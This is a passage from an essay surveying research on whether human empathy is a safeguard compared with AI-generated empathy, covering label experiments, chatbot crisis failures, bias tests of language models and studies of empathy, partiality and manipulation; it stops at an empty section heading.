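Ruben and colleagues also tested how readers' beliefs about who wrote an answer affect their ratings. Each of 1,454 people read one patient's question, imagined having asked it, and rated one answer for empathy from 1 to 5. The researchers told some of them the truth about who had written the answer and misled the others.

| Actual author | Readers told "physician" | Readers told "chatbot" |
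|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| Physician | 2.58 | 2.33 |

The chatbot's words scored about one point higher than the doctors', while the "physician" label added about 0.3 points. So the chatbot still scored higher than the doctors when both were labelled accurately, including on trust. In an earlier experiment, however, people felt equally heard by AI and by humans when the labels were accurate, according to Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*.

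*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 people received replies about their own emotional situations. AI wrote every reply, but the researchers told some people that a human had. Those people rated the replies as more empathetic and supportive than the others did, and felt better after reading them. Their ratings were lower if they suspected that AI had helped the supposed human.

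*It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, describes one set of these studies, in which researchers prompted the AI to stress understanding, shared feeling or care. Labelling replies as human or AI made almost no difference to how empathetic people found the ones that stressed understanding. Replies that stressed shared feeling or care seemed more empathetic when people thought a human had written them. This is reasonable, because "I feel this with you" is true only if the writer feels it, whereas the accuracy of a description of someone's mood doesn't depend on who wrote it.

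Rubin and colleagues also let people choose between an immediate reply from AI and a slower reply from a human, and many chose to wait. Some were willing to wait just to have a person read their story, with no reply at all, so better wording can't have been their reason.

*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) found a weaker effect. Participants rated advice to a friend facing a breakup, half of it written by humans and half by GPT-4. In the first experiment, with 641 people, labelling the advice as human or AI made no statistically significant difference to the ratings. But 288 of 931 participants had been dropped because they failed to recall their instructions correctly, which suggests that the labels were easy to miss. In the second experiment, with 500 people, the researchers repeated the label on every page, and the AI label lowered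 average ratings of overall quality from 3.91 to 3.60 and of emotional empathy from 3.41 to 3.08, on a five-point scale.

These results are close to those of the earlier work, although Festor and colleagues present them as a challenge to it. Even in their first experiment, every average score was lower when advice was labelled as coming from AI than when it was labelled as human, which suggests a small penalty for the AI label. Their readers were also judging advice meant for somebody else, so they had less reason to care whether a person had written it. Whatever the label, GPT-4's advice scored higher than human advice for understanding and concern, but not for shared feeling.

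*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) reports four studies in which people repeatedly chose whether a human or an AI would respond. They chose the human 57 to 62 per cent of the time, but rated the AI's replies higher. In the last study, 148 people described six situations from their own lives and later received real replies to up to two of them, from ChatGPT-4o or from other online participants. They chose humans 58.4 per cent of the time, but rated the AI's replies about a quarter of a point higher on a seven-point scale, both for empathy and for how heard they felt.

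The AI's lead depended on the quality of the human replies. It was more than 0.8 points over replies by undergraduate assistants, but only about 0.2 over a selected set that included some by trained crisis responders. People also rated only the sources they had chosen, so those who picked AI may have been more inclined to like what it wrote. The human replies came from strangers, so these studies did not compare ChatGPT with friends or family.

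Researchers who disagree about the value of AI's empathy largely agree on this evidence. *AI-Generated Empathy* (Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2026), a review with authors from both sides, concludes that people rate AI's language higher, rate it lower when they believe it comes from AI, and still prefer human empathy. According to APS Observer's *Teaching* column on the review, most of the research is short-term, so it can't show how people feel about a chatbot after a year of confiding in it.

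The label experiments support the argument from relationship, but not the claim that human empathy prevents harm. Identically worded replies contain the same good advice and the same mistakes under either label, so people's preference for the human label can't come from the reply being safer.

### Whether kind words are enough

*In praise of empathic AI* (Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for machines expressing empathy. Inzlicht and Cameron wrote it with Paul Bloom, the critic who likened empathy to a spotlight, and Jason D'Cruz, who defended that spotlight in cases like GH's. They set aside whether AI can really empathise and consider how its words affect the person who receives them. If more people feel heard, they argue, more people may flourish. People often tell a computer things they would hide from a person, because they are less afraid of being judged.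 A chatbot also doesn't tire, and in the four researchers' own trials ChatGPT comforted strangers as readily as anyone else.

The four researchers acknowledge that AI sympathy could do harm. Passing off a chatbot's sympathy as human would be manipulative. People used to endless patience might find their friends' sympathy inadequate, and might leave consoling others to AI until they got worse at it themselves. Unconditional sympathy might also encourage someone who wants to exploit a partner. The researchers say that empathy needs moral discernment to do good, and they leave open whether AI has any.

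The psychologist Anat Perry is the main critic. According to Inzlicht and colleagues, she argues in *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy* (2023) that people may feel most cared for when someone willingly makes an effort for them, because this shows that they matter. A friend who listens all evening gives up that time, while a chatbot gives up nothing and would do the same for anybody.

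The philosophers Carlos Montemayor and Abrol Fairweather and the psychiatrist Jodi Halpern raise a more basic objection in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI* (2022). According to Festor and colleagues, the three hold that AI can imitate cognitive empathy but will fail at emotional empathy, because it cannot experience what the other person feels. On this view, better wording would not give AI emotional empathy.

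In *AI Should Develop Human Empathy, Not Replace It*, Landes and Everett call AI's empathy fake and worry that it changes our idea of empathy, turning a human virtue into a product that people buy from technology companies. They would rather use chatbots to train people, for example by having one play a distressed patient while a student practises responding. They argue that any empathy the student gained would be real, regardless of how it was acquired. But they admit that nobody knows whether such training would work, or whether relying on it would weaken the skill it was meant to build.

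Wenger and colleagues tested a prediction based on Perry's claim about effort by asking people how much effort had gone into each reply. As Perry would expect, people felt more heard when a reply seemed to have taken more effort. But they thought the AI had put in more effort than the humans. The researchers suggest that some participants may have answered as if a person had written the AI's replies. Perry later described her own experiments in a May 2026 talk called *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI*. In those experiments, perceived human effort strongly predicted empathy, trust and support.

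In *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026), Perry gives a better reason why effort matters, which is that genuine empathy helps predict how someone will act later. If a colleague stays late to listen to you, she may well help you next month too. An automated message gives you no basis for that prediction, however kind it is. Perry's argument holds even if people rate the chatbot's message more highly. It also describes roughly what a safeguard needs, a person who will act when needed. But people can misread the signal, since a colleague who sounds devoted may never help.

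Others reply that empathy shouldn't be judged by the recipient's opinion of it. *Do you feel like (A)I feel?* points out that a parent's empathy is good for a child whether or not the child thinks it genuine, and that therapy can help people who distrust therapists. Recipients' ratings therefore don't prove whether a reply helped, and this includes the lower ratings given to replies labeled as AI.

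Some of the dispute is about whether the contests are fair. The psychologist Molly Crockett argued in the *Guardian* in February 2025 that they favour AI because they reduce human empathy to written replies to strangers. Inzlicht and Cameron, in *AI Alarmism Trades on Fear, Not Facts*, answer that huge numbers of people already look for comfort this way. They also accuse Crockett of comparing AI with an ideal friend, when real friends and therapists are sometimes tired, distracted or responding without much feeling.

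Their answer works for online forums, but a reader commenting on their essay raised a harder objection, that the contests test how well empathy is performed. If AI wrote the most convincing letter of bitter envy, we would not conclude that it was more envious than we are.

Inzlicht and colleagues have good evidence that AI-generated words comfort people. Perry and other critics seem right that those words don't show that the AI feels anything. But for the argument that human empathy is a safeguard, the missing feeling matters only if it leaves people less safe, and ratings of AI responses provide little evidence about whether it does.

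### When someone is in danger

In a study by Ovsyannikova and colleagues, raters judged AI's written replies more compassionate than those of trained crisis responders, even when they were told which replies came from AI. But the raters scored only written replies to short descriptions of people's experiences. Those scores don't measure other parts of a crisis responder's work, such as finding out whether a caller has already taken an overdose and keeping them talking until help arrives.

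*Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care* (Rahsepar Meadi, Sillekens and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 101 articles about chatbots in the role of therapist. The most common safety concern, raised in 20 articles, was how a chatbot would respond to a crisis or to someone considering suicide. In one case, a user posing as a child told a mental health chatbot that they had been raped. The chatbot said it was sorry, then told the user that how much they cared about connection was "really kind of beautiful".

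That reply acknowledges the trouble, expresses sorrow and affirms the speaker, all features that raise empathy ratings. But it fails at the first link of the chain, because it shows no sign that the system had detected a child in danger. Another chatbot, Tessa, gave harmful weight-loss tips to people with eating disorders before the US National Eating Disorders Association took it offline.

These incidents show what can happen, but not how often. Only 11 of the 101 articles used empirical methods, and the search ended in September 2024, so the review doesn't show how today's models would perform. A current model would very probably recognise the child's message as an emergency. Some authors also think chatbots could reduce suicidal thoughts, and a chatbot may be the only support available in the middle of the night.

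Less obvious cases remain worrying. Ong warns, in the Association for Psychological Science's article, that validating language can do serious harm in the wrong context, for instance if someone is considering suicide. Suppose a man writes that his family would be better off without him and that he has finally found peace. A reply that tells him his feelings are valid and that he deserves peace might score well for warmth, and it might also help to kill him. (Warmth that slides into flattery or dependence is a wider problem.)

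Howcroft and colleagues conclude from their review that text chatbots are "unlikely to cause harm through deficits in empathy". If they mean expressed empathy, their evidence offers some support, at least for the kinds of message in their studies. It can't support the claim for cognitive empathy or compassion, because the raters were not the patients and could judge only whether a reply seemed to reflect an understanding of the patient. The reviewers also caution that inaccurate medical advice could outweigh any gain in warmth, and that nobody knows whether the higher empathy scores lead to better health.

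The human scores don't support the empathy argument either. The empathy ratings don't show whether the rushed doctors on AskDocs spotted more or fewer emergencies than ChatGPT, and a preference for human listeners doesn't show that people notice more emergencies. A fair test would give people and current chatbots the same conversations, some with a hidden danger, and record how often each noticed it, what each did next, and how often each raised a false alarm.

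Even a chatbot that passed this test would need a way to get help to the user. Some articles in Rahsepar Meadi and colleagues' review recommend that apps display local helpline numbers or let users add a trusted relative's contact details. Some commercial chatbots can already connect a user to a mental health professional immediately, but they usually charge for it.

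## Whom empathy helps and whom it leaves out

If people have a concern for others that AI lacks, it is a reliable safeguard only if it makes them act and reaches those who most need protection. Psychologists have fairly good evidence that compassion makes people act. They also have evidence that it often favours people for reasons unrelated to need, such as the helper knowing their name and face or belonging to the same group.

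### Helping when it is easy to leave

Daniel Batson's empathy-altruism hypothesis holds that compassion gives people a motive whose final goal is another person's welfare. According to the National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009), the orthodox view in Western thought is instead that people help others for their own benefit. The French writer La Rochefoucauld called even the most disinterested love "a kind of bargain".

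It is hard to test whether empathy leads people to help unselfishly, because selfish and unselfish helpers often do the same thing. One person may help to relieve their own distress at seeing someone suffer, and another because they want the sufferer to be better off. Batson gave people an easy way to leave without helping, which those who only wanted to relieve their own distress would be more likely to take.

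| What the observer wants | If leaving is hard | If leaving is easy |
|---|---|---|
| To stop feeling bad | Helps | Leaves |
| The other person to be better off | Helps | Helps |

In the experiment with Carol, the student with broken legs, listeners had an easy way out if they would never have to see her again. Those who attended to the facts behaved like the first observer in the table, and those who imagined her feelings behaved like the second.

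The result is evidence against one selfish motive, the wish to get away from an unpleasant sight, but it does not rule out others. People may help to avoid feeling guilty later, which walking out of the laboratory would not prevent. The psychologist Robert Cialdini and his colleagues argued that imagining another person's feelings makes people see something of themselves in that person, so that helping the person is partly helping themselves.

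A care worker's guilt would protect her client as well as her compassion would, so empathy can be a safeguard even when the motive for helping isn't purely altruistic. Cialdini's explanation would matter more if it is right, because it implies that people will do less for those in whom they can't see themselves.

Empathy can also outweigh people's usual ideas of fairness. In a dictator game, one player receives money and decides how much of it to give to another. In *Empathy promotes altruistic behavior in economic interactions*, players normally divided real money fairly evenly. After the researchers showed them a suffering recipient and encouraged them to empathise, the players gave away over 70 per cent, and the rise in their empathic feelings accounted for the increase. Few people would object, since only the givers lost anything, but a caseworker moved in the same way gives away places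 and hours that belong to other applicants.

In medicine it is harder to tell what empathy causes. The research that Schaich Borg and Read cite links feeling cared for with taking one's medication, but this doesn't show that empathy is the cause. A patient who is recovering may think more kindly of the doctor. A doctor with long appointments has time to be both warm and careful, and the carefulness may help more than the warmth. Researchers could test the cause by training randomly chosen doctors in empathy and comparing their patients' health with that of other doctors' patients. Even a clear benefit would reach only the patients who got an appointment.

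### The girl on the waiting list

In 1995 Batson and his colleagues published two experiments on conflicts between compassion and justice. In one, participants learned about Sheri Summers, a sick child waiting for help, and could move her into a group that would receive help immediately, ahead of children with stronger claims. Participants whom the researchers had induced to empathise with her were significantly more likely to move her up than the others, who tended to leave her where the rules had placed her.

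In the other experiment, participants acted as supervisors and assigned workers to tasks. Again, those led to empathise with one worker were more likely to favour that worker. Afterwards, the supervisors who had shown partiality agreed with everyone else that it was less fair and less moral, so they had acted against their own sense of justice. An agency that reminds its staff to be fair may therefore be telling them something they already believe.

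Persson and Savulescu (2017), in *The Moral Importance of Reflective Empathy*, point out that the waiting-list result counts against a common criticism of empathy, that it doesn't motivate people much, since participants broke a rule they accepted for a girl they would never meet. Persson and Savulescu think the better objection is that empathy leads people astray *because* it motivates them. In the four-link chain, this is a failure of the third link, since the reviewer notices and cares but then does the wrong thing.

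### Who gets noticed

The standard example of misdirected empathy is "Baby Jessica", who was trapped in a well while television cameras filmed her rescue. In *Empathy Is a Moral Force*, the psychologist Jamil Zaki writes that donors sent her hundreds of thousands of dollars while ignoring countless others suffering at the same time. Psychologists call this the identified victim effect.

Jessica was both identified and the only victim, and either fact might explain the donations. Kogut and Ritov (2005) studied whether it matters that there is only one victim, and Majumder, Tai and colleagues repeated and extended one of their experiments in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* (2024). The size of the effect, and whether it depends on there being only one victim, are still open to argument. The distinction hardly matters in many offices, because the applicant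 across the desk is both single and identified, while the people further down the list are neither.

Group membership has a similar effect. Zaki reports that empathy reliably drops when the sufferer differs from the observer in race, politics or age, and even when experimenters have just assigned the two to different, meaningless groups. IAI's *The campaign against empathy must be resisted* defends empathy but accepts this evidence. It describes a 2018 study in which people's brains reacted more strongly to the sight of an injured hand when the hand belonged to a member of their own group. A weaker brain reaction to an outsider's injury is what one would expect if people treated outsiders worse, but it doesn't show that they would.

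This partiality doesn't require dislike. *Expectations of Intergroup Empathy Bias Emerge by Early Childhood* examined what children and adults expect people to feel about one another. Only older children, aged 9 to 12, and adults expected people to enjoy an outsider's misfortune, and only when the groups were on bad terms. The researchers suggest that such biases may come more from an early expectation of warmth towards one's own group than from hostility towards others. If people's actual feelings follow the same pattern, a reviewer who wishes everyone in a group well can still disadvantage the whole group.

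Hiring unusually empathetic staff may not solve the problem. In research reported by Kellogg Insight (2018), people with egalitarian views expressed more empathy than anti-egalitarians for victims of low social status, but less for victims of high status, such as a wealthy executive. Anti-egalitarians felt a moderate amount of empathy for everyone, while egalitarians' empathy varied more with the victim's status. A benefits office that chose staff by how strongly they responded to one poor applicant might therefore choose those whose sympathy depends most on the applicant's status. The office might still reasonably want people who feel most for the poor, since the poor usually need more help.

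### Bloom's case for compassion guided by reason

Paul Bloom, the critic who compared empathy to a spotlight, objects to using shared feeling to decide what is right. The title of his book, *Against Empathy*, can suggest a broader objection. In an interview for Social Science Bites, *Paul Bloom on Empathy* (2026), he says that the world needs more compassion and that nobody can do much good without understanding other people. He also likes affective empathy in some situations, such as when a parent enjoys a child's first taste of something.

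Bloom objects that empathy is biased, because people feel more for those who are attractive, familiar or close by. He knows that a stranger in Africa matters as much as his neighbour, but emotionally, anonymous strangers "don't count at all". Persson and Savulescu also quote him as saying that we cannot empathise with "more than one or two people at the same time", so our feelings do not grow with the number of victims. Empathy is also short-sighted, because next year's distress is harder to imagine than today's.

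Bloom would replace empathy with compassion, which is felt from more of a distance, along with intelligence, self-control and "a sense of justice", according to a passage reprinted in Yale Alumni Magazine's *Quoted*. In Sheri's case, this would roughly mean wanting all the children on the list to do well and using reason to work out which child had the strongest claim. The person deciding would then need self-control to leave Sheri where she was, having just listened to her story.

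Some people already live a little like this. Bloom's example is effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their money or careers, often for strangers or for animals that aren't cute. He admits there aren't many of them. But many people have learned to distrust their own racial prejudices, and he hopes they could learn to distrust their tendency to favor those who are close to them or cute in the same way.

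Bloom also admits that people who follow his advice may not be thanked for it. His colleague George Newman found that people preferred a man who did nothing for anyone to a man who helped others in a calculating way. A hospital that trained its staff to follow Bloom's advice might make better decisions but receive more complaints. Bloom finds the advice hard to follow because he is, by his own description, overly empathic. He says he would do a lot for a friend or a student but can barely motivate himself to help people starving abroad.

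In his article *Against Empathy*, the philosopher Jesse Prinz asks whether anyone would want empathetic juries, judges or hospital ethicists. He thinks concern fares only somewhat better than empathy, and bases moral judgement on other emotions, including anger, guilt and disgust. These don't seem like an improvement for a reviewer. People get angry on behalf of their own side too, and a fair process should guard against disgust at a dirty or disfigured applicant.

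### Can people widen their empathy?

Bloom's critics mostly accept the evidence of bias. They disagree with him about what to do next.

Persson and Savulescu reply that compassion has the same faults as empathy. People feel more compassion for friends than for strangers, and more for one identifiable person than for a crowd. If compassion as Bloom describes it avoids these faults, that must be because reason corrects it, and reason could correct empathy too. They also ask what would make people care about others if empathy disappeared. Cognitive empathy would not, since con men have plenty of it.

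Persson and Savulescu base their own proposal on the fact that imagination is partly voluntary. People hardly think about severe pain that is due next year, though they would worry immediately if it were due this afternoon. But they can remind themselves that it will hurt just as much when it comes, deliberately imagine it, and then book an operation to prevent it. Their proposal is to use imagination in the same way to care properly about a large group. One can pick any member, vividly imagine that person's suffering, and then remember that every other member's suffering is just as real. Persson and Savulescu expect this to make concern for the group much stronger, though still weaker than it ought to be.

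The method is demanding for someone with a full caseload, and it requires the reviewer to know that the group exists. A reviewer who reads one file at a time has no particular reason to picture someone from another file.

Zaki is more optimistic because he thinks that people who fail to empathise often could if they wanted to. People avoid empathising when it would be painful, cost them money, or make it harder to win. They try harder when they are lonely or believe that their peers value empathy. In one set of studies, Zaki and his colleagues Karina Schumann and Carol Dweck persuaded some participants that people can develop empathy. Those participants became more willing to empathise, especially with people outside their own group or when they expected it to be painful.

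Recent evidence suggests that AI can help with this. *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* (Bashardoust, Bykanova and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,358 people in total. Participants had a short conversation with a language model that interviewed them about their views, encouraged empathy, or led them through a role-play. Another version only corrected false beliefs. The conversations increased support for refugees, a group that often gets little sympathy. But supporting a policy after a conversation is easier than giving a refugee's application as much attention as a neighbour's when busy.

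If people empathise when it suits their goals, as Zaki holds, staff will learn to empathise less in an office that rewards speed. Where the office rewards satisfied clients, they will learn to empathise with the clients who fill in the survey. Zaki also concedes that utilitarian principles, which aim at the most good for the most people, guide policy more clearly than feeling does. He defends empathy mainly as motivation for individuals who already have sound principles. He argues that principles are hard to follow when one is hungry or distracted, whereas emotions still push people to act.

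That is a good reason to want compassionate staff, but managing the waiting list still requires something else. Oxford University Press (2015), in a blog post that also defends empathy, agrees. It calls empathy's limits a flaw but not a fatal one, since a society in which everyone always tried to help everyone might come to a halt. It recommends that people step back, calm down and apply fairness.

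### What an impartial rule can miss

Other defenders think Bloom overlooks what people learn through empathy. *An Epistemic Case* (2014), a philosophical defence of empathy, traces the fear of empathetic judges to the assumptions that empathy is merely an emotional response and that emotions interfere with good judgement. If empathy is also a way of understanding someone, this objection to empathetic judges is incomplete, because understanding people less does not make a judge more impartial.

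The philosopher Olivia Bailey has defended this kind of understanding as valuable in itself. Bloom partly agrees about close relationships. He tells Social Science Bites that when his wife is furious with someone, she wants him to get angry too, not just say that he understands. But a reviewer can understand an applicant for home care well and still give her place to someone the reviewer understands better. The value of being understood is a reason for officials to listen to people, but not a basis for dividing up the hours of care.

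Impartial rules can be unfair in ways that nobody sees until someone looks closely at a case, and this is the reply that matters most for oversight. GH's low credit score was unfair in this way, which went unnoticed until a columnist read her letter.

In Sheri's case, the list already reflected the children's claims and empathy made people override it, whereas in GH's case the score had left out a fact that was relevant to what she deserved. A reviewer who feels moved by an applicant could be in either position and can't tell which from the feeling alone.

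### Whether AI has favourites too

Batson's participants favoured the child they had empathised with, so an AI system that stayed fair after expressing sympathy would have an advantage. Inzlicht and colleagues thought in 2024 that ChatGPT might be such a system. They gave it prompts based on classic empathy experiments, and it expressed empathy equally for different ethnic, racial and religious groups. It also declined to give unfair priority to the people it had expressed sympathy for, citing norms of fairness. These were informal trials, and larger tests since have found more bias.

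*Are LLMs Empathetic to All?* (2025) gave four families of models the same emotional experiences but changed the user's age, gender and culture. The empathy in the replies varied substantially. Some variation may be appropriate, because a grieving teenager and a grieving grandfather may want to hear different things, and the researchers also examined whether the differences matched people's real emotional experiences. The results of *The Biased Oracle* (2025), which studied medical explanations written by GPT-4o, are harder to justify. Human raters found less affective empathy in explanations written for African women than in those for European women. When GPT and Claude scored the same explanations, neither model's scores differed significantly between the two groups. The human raters were four members of the research team, so the result needs repeating, but it is a reason to be wary of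 using one model to check another for this kind of bias.

In *CompAIssionate Other*, the most detailed test, Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) took 1,154 social media posts about suicidal thoughts or self-harm and 153 about loneliness or lack of love. They made 16 versions of each post, one unchanged and 15 with only a short sentence added at the start, such as "I'm Muslim" or "I'm straight". Two of the added sentences mentioned only being a student or a teacher. Six models answered every version under two sets of instructions, which produced more than 40,000 replies per model.

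On average, the models recognised suicide risk and pointed to crisis services at similar rates for writers with marginalised and majority identities. But when a writer disclosed a marginalised identity, several models more often blamed the distress on prejudice or hardship, although nothing in the post supported this. For example, a gay man worried about his job might receive a warm reply about the burden of stigma. Goel and colleagues call this "compassionate othering", which means treating someone sympathetically but mainly as a member of a group.

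Opening a message with a majority identity, such as "I'm White", is just as abrupt as opening with "I'm gay", but it led to fewer such explanations. This weakens the defence that the models assumed identity was relevant because people usually mention things that are. The study tested no human listeners, who might well make the same assumption. Several of the six models, including GPT-4o-mini, were also small or old.

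Models have learned from human writing, and they reproduce some human sympathies closely. *Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups* (2025) reports that models predicted the familiar gaps by race, nationality and religion when researchers assigned group identities to both an observer and a sufferer. This pattern would be a fault if it shaped a decision, but predicting it correctly is not. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested whether models share the human tendency to think better of people's moral character merely because somebody has wronged them. On a nine-point scale, DeepSeek V3.1 rated victims half a point higher, close to the human figure, and Gemini 2.5 Flash rated them 1.9 points higher.

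Tests that make models allocate something scarce are closer to the waiting list. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), people and models chose which of two patients should get a kidney, in a case where past behaviour could count. Of the human participants, 67.6 per cent chose the same patient, and most of the rest preferred to choose at random. Most models chose at random. They often acknowledged that a patient was responsible for what had happened but set this aside for the sake of equal treatment, and the more capable models did so more. Llama-4-Scout was an exception, and almost always chose the patient most people had chosen.

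Whether the models' choice is better depends on whether responsibility should count, and people disagree about that. The choice does look more like fairness than sympathy. However, *FairFund-Bench* (2026) suggests that such results depend on the question's wording. It asked models to divide money among five requests for aid. With neutral wording, the median model gave $165 more to people whose need came from circumstances beyond their control than to people who had caused their own need. Adding an instruction to consider who was "most deserving of support" raised the gap to $381, and even an instruction to consider who would benefit most raised it to $280. The ranking of the models changed less than the amounts did.

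An agency could therefore change who gets help by editing half a sentence, perhaps without noticing. But it could detect the change by giving a model the same application a thousand times with only the name changed and counting the differences in its responses. This test wouldn't work on a human reviewer, who would recognise the application by the second or third reading.

### One applicant and forty others

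Suppose a council offers one respite-care place a week, and an AI system ranks the waiting list by need. A reviewer meets the woman who is 41st in line. She looks after a husband with dementia and hasn't slept properly since March. The reviewer moves her to the top.

She now waits 40 weeks less, and 40 other families each wait one week more. The total amount of waiting is the same as before, so the move does good only if a week of waiting is worse for her than for the people she overtakes. If *h* is the harm that a week's delay does to her, and *h̄* is the average harm it does to each of them, then

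change in total harm = 40 × (*h̄* − *h*)

The total harm falls when *h* is greater than *h̄*, but the reviewer has just spent an hour learning about *h* and knows nothing about *h̄*. If the system has ordered the list correctly, everyone the woman overtakes needs the place at least as much as she does, so moving her up can't reduce the harm. The added harm is also spread across 40 families, at one week each, so it's unlikely that any of them will notice.

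Nobody else is likely to object either. Zitek, Giurge and Smith (2023), in *Recognizing and Correcting Positive Bias*, use "positive bias" for undeserved benefits from preferential treatment, such as when a driver gets a warning instead of a speeding ticket because of their appearance. They observe that people who receive such benefits seem unlikely to object. The woman will be grateful, and the reviewer will believe that human oversight worked.

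An office could show the reviewer a few of the 40 files before she confirms the change. This would help her imagine someone on the other side of the decision, as Persson and Savulescu recommend, and give her some idea of *h̄*. It would take time, and she might come to favour the best-written file.

The reviewer might also be right about the woman. Perhaps the system counts only daytime hours of care. Moving the woman up the list would help her but not the other carers who are up at night. If the reviewer can get the council to count night hours too, the system can reorder the whole list, which will also help families she has never met.

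## How empathy is used to manipulate

The carer who was 41st in line for respite told the truth, and nobody intended her story to distort the waiting list. But another applicant might notice that the reviewer softens at any mention of sleepless nights, and invent some. That applicant would be using empathy to work out what moves the reviewer, and the reviewer's sympathy would then help the wrong person. AI systems can now be on either side of such an exchange, because people can be moved by a chatbot's warm words and can also feel sorry for it.

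### Persuasion, comfort and manipulation

Philosophers find it easier to give examples of manipulation than to define it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists ways a man called Irving might get Tonya to do what he wants. He could nag her, threaten to sulk, make her doubt her judgement so that she relies on his, or heighten a fear she has about the alternative.

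In *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020), the philosopher Robert Noggle describes manipulation as neither rational persuasion nor coercion. Some philosophers think it is a kind of trickery, and others think it is a kind of pressure. Noggle points out that each view fits only some of the clear cases. For example, making someone doubt herself looks like trickery, while sulking looks like pressure.

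The trickery view is the more influential, according to *Interpersonal Manipulation*. On this view, roughly, manipulators try to make someone believe, want or feel something that the manipulators themselves think is unjustified. A salesman who sincerely but wrongly believes that a widow needs a stairlift is making a mistake, but if he knows that she can manage the stairs and plays on her terror of falling, he is manipulating her. A working definition that also covers pressure is that manipulation means influencing someone by trickery, or by pressure short of coercion, instead of by reasons one thinks are good.

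It is possible to affect someone's emotions without manipulating them. Suppose a surgeon truthfully tells a patient that delaying his heart operation would be dangerous. This may frighten him, but the fear fits the danger, so the surgeon is persuading him. A nurse who sits with him until he is calmer is comforting him, and leaves the decision to him. But if the patient's brother knows that the patient dreads being a burden, and falsely tells him that his daughter will have to give up her job if he refuses the operation, the brother is manipulating him, even if the operation is a good idea.

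Comforting someone can also manipulate them. A nurse who promises that everything will be fine, but doubts it, wants the patient to believe something she thinks is unjustified. On the trickery view, this is a small manipulation, even if it is kind. It may be harmless the night before surgery, but it could do a lot of harm while the patient is still deciding whether to have the operation.

### Understanding without concern

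Irving could nag Tonya without knowing anything about her. But to frighten her effectively or make her feel guilty, he needs cognitive empathy, because he has to know what she fears and whom she would hate to let down. Compassion would make him reluctant to use this knowledge against her, and affective empathy would make her distress unpleasant for him too. If he has only cognitive empathy, he has neither of these reasons to stop.

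In *Our assumption of a lack of empathy in dark traits* (Sutton, 2025), the psychologist Nadja Heym says she had always thought manipulative people needed cognitive empathy "to manipulate, deceive and control others" but might not share their feelings. Her best-known study found a more complicated pattern.

*The Dark Empath* (Heym, Kibowski and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 991 people online, many of them students or paid online workers. One questionnaire measured three "dark" traits: narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism, which is a cynical readiness to exploit others. Another measured cognitive and affective empathy. The researchers then used a statistical method to sort people with similar patterns of answers into four groups. The 331 "typicals" had average empathy and low dark traits, and the 357 "empaths" had high empathy and low dark traits. Another 128 people had high dark traits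 and low empathy, the combination psychologists expected. The remaining 175, whom the researchers named "dark empaths", had high dark traits and high empathy.

In one part of the study, 301 participants also reported how often in the past year they had excluded people, made malicious jokes about them or made them feel guilty. The table gives each group's average score, with the possible range in brackets.

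| Group | People | Excluding others (10–50) | Malicious humour (9–45) | Inducing guilt (6–30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High dark traits, low empathy | 17 | 26.4 | 23.9 | 17.5 |
| Dark empaths | 31 | 16.0 | 14.5 | 10.3 |
| Typicals | 117 | 14.4 | 12.8 | 8.4 |
| Empaths | 136 | 14.2 | 11.8 | 8.3 |

Dark empaths were much closer to typical people than to the group with dark traits and little empathy. They reported inducing guilt more often than typical people did, but the difference in malicious humour was no longer significant after a stricter statistical correction. The comparison included only 31 dark empaths.

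In the study, the researchers didn't observe anyone manipulating others or test whether dark empaths use their understanding of people to choose how to hurt them. The study therefore can't support popular articles, which often portray dark empaths as charming people who study their victims and then exploit them. All the scores were self-reported. Dark empaths also had the highest average score for grandiosity, and people with a high opinion of themselves may overrate how well they understand others.

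The number of groups is also uncertain. One statistical test favoured five, but the fifth would have contained under 2 per cent of the sample, so the researchers chose four. Heym and Sumich later wrote that unpublished results indicated two more groups.

Taken at face value, the results suggest that empathy restrains people with dark traits somewhat. Heym and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people with more social intelligence were more aggressive, especially in indirect ways, once the researchers controlled for empathy. This fits the idea that understanding people is most dangerous without concern for them. But the restraint seems weak in the general population. Heym and colleagues cite an analysis of 86 studies that found a correlation of only −0.11 between empathy and aggression, which would explain about 1 per cent of the variation in aggression between people.

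An employer who used an empathy questionnaire to select carers would therefore gain little protection, because dark empaths would score well, and so would anyone who could guess which answers the employer wanted.

### Feeling with someone and harming them

Fritz Breithaupt, a scholar of German literature and cognitive science, thinks that even shared feeling can lead people to do harm. In *The Bad Things We Do because of Empathy* (2018), he defines empathy as "co-experiencing the situation of another". This is close to affective empathy, but also covers situations without one strong emotion, such as facing a difficult decision.

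In *The Dark Sides of Empathy* (2019), Breithaupt argues that empathy is a prerequisite for deliberate cruelty. A bully who had no idea what humiliation is like would find it hard to humiliate anyone, and would get less pleasure from it. Breithaupt also describes "manipulative empathy", or putting someone in a situation so that their emotional response will be easy to understand and share. Sadists do this to cause suffering, but a grandmother also does it when she chooses a present partly for the pleasure of watching a child open it. Unlike Irving, who wants Tonya to do something, these people want to share the feeling they produce.

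Breithaupt's concept of filtered empathy is more relevant to care. He suggests that some helpers identify mainly with the role of rescuer and care about the other person only as someone to rescue. They expect thanks or visible improvement, may become resentful if they get neither, and tend to prolong the other person's dependence. A home carer of this kind might be devoted to an old man who can't leave the house, but find reasons why he shouldn't try walking to the shop.

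Breithaupt shows that empathy can work in these ways, but not how often it does. He acknowledges there is little research on empathy in overprotective parents, another of his examples, and he offers several possible explanations of sadistic pleasure without choosing between them. He doesn't want people to give up empathy. He aims to show that it is a powerful way of experiencing the world, which people can use well or badly.

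### What happens when developers make AI warmer

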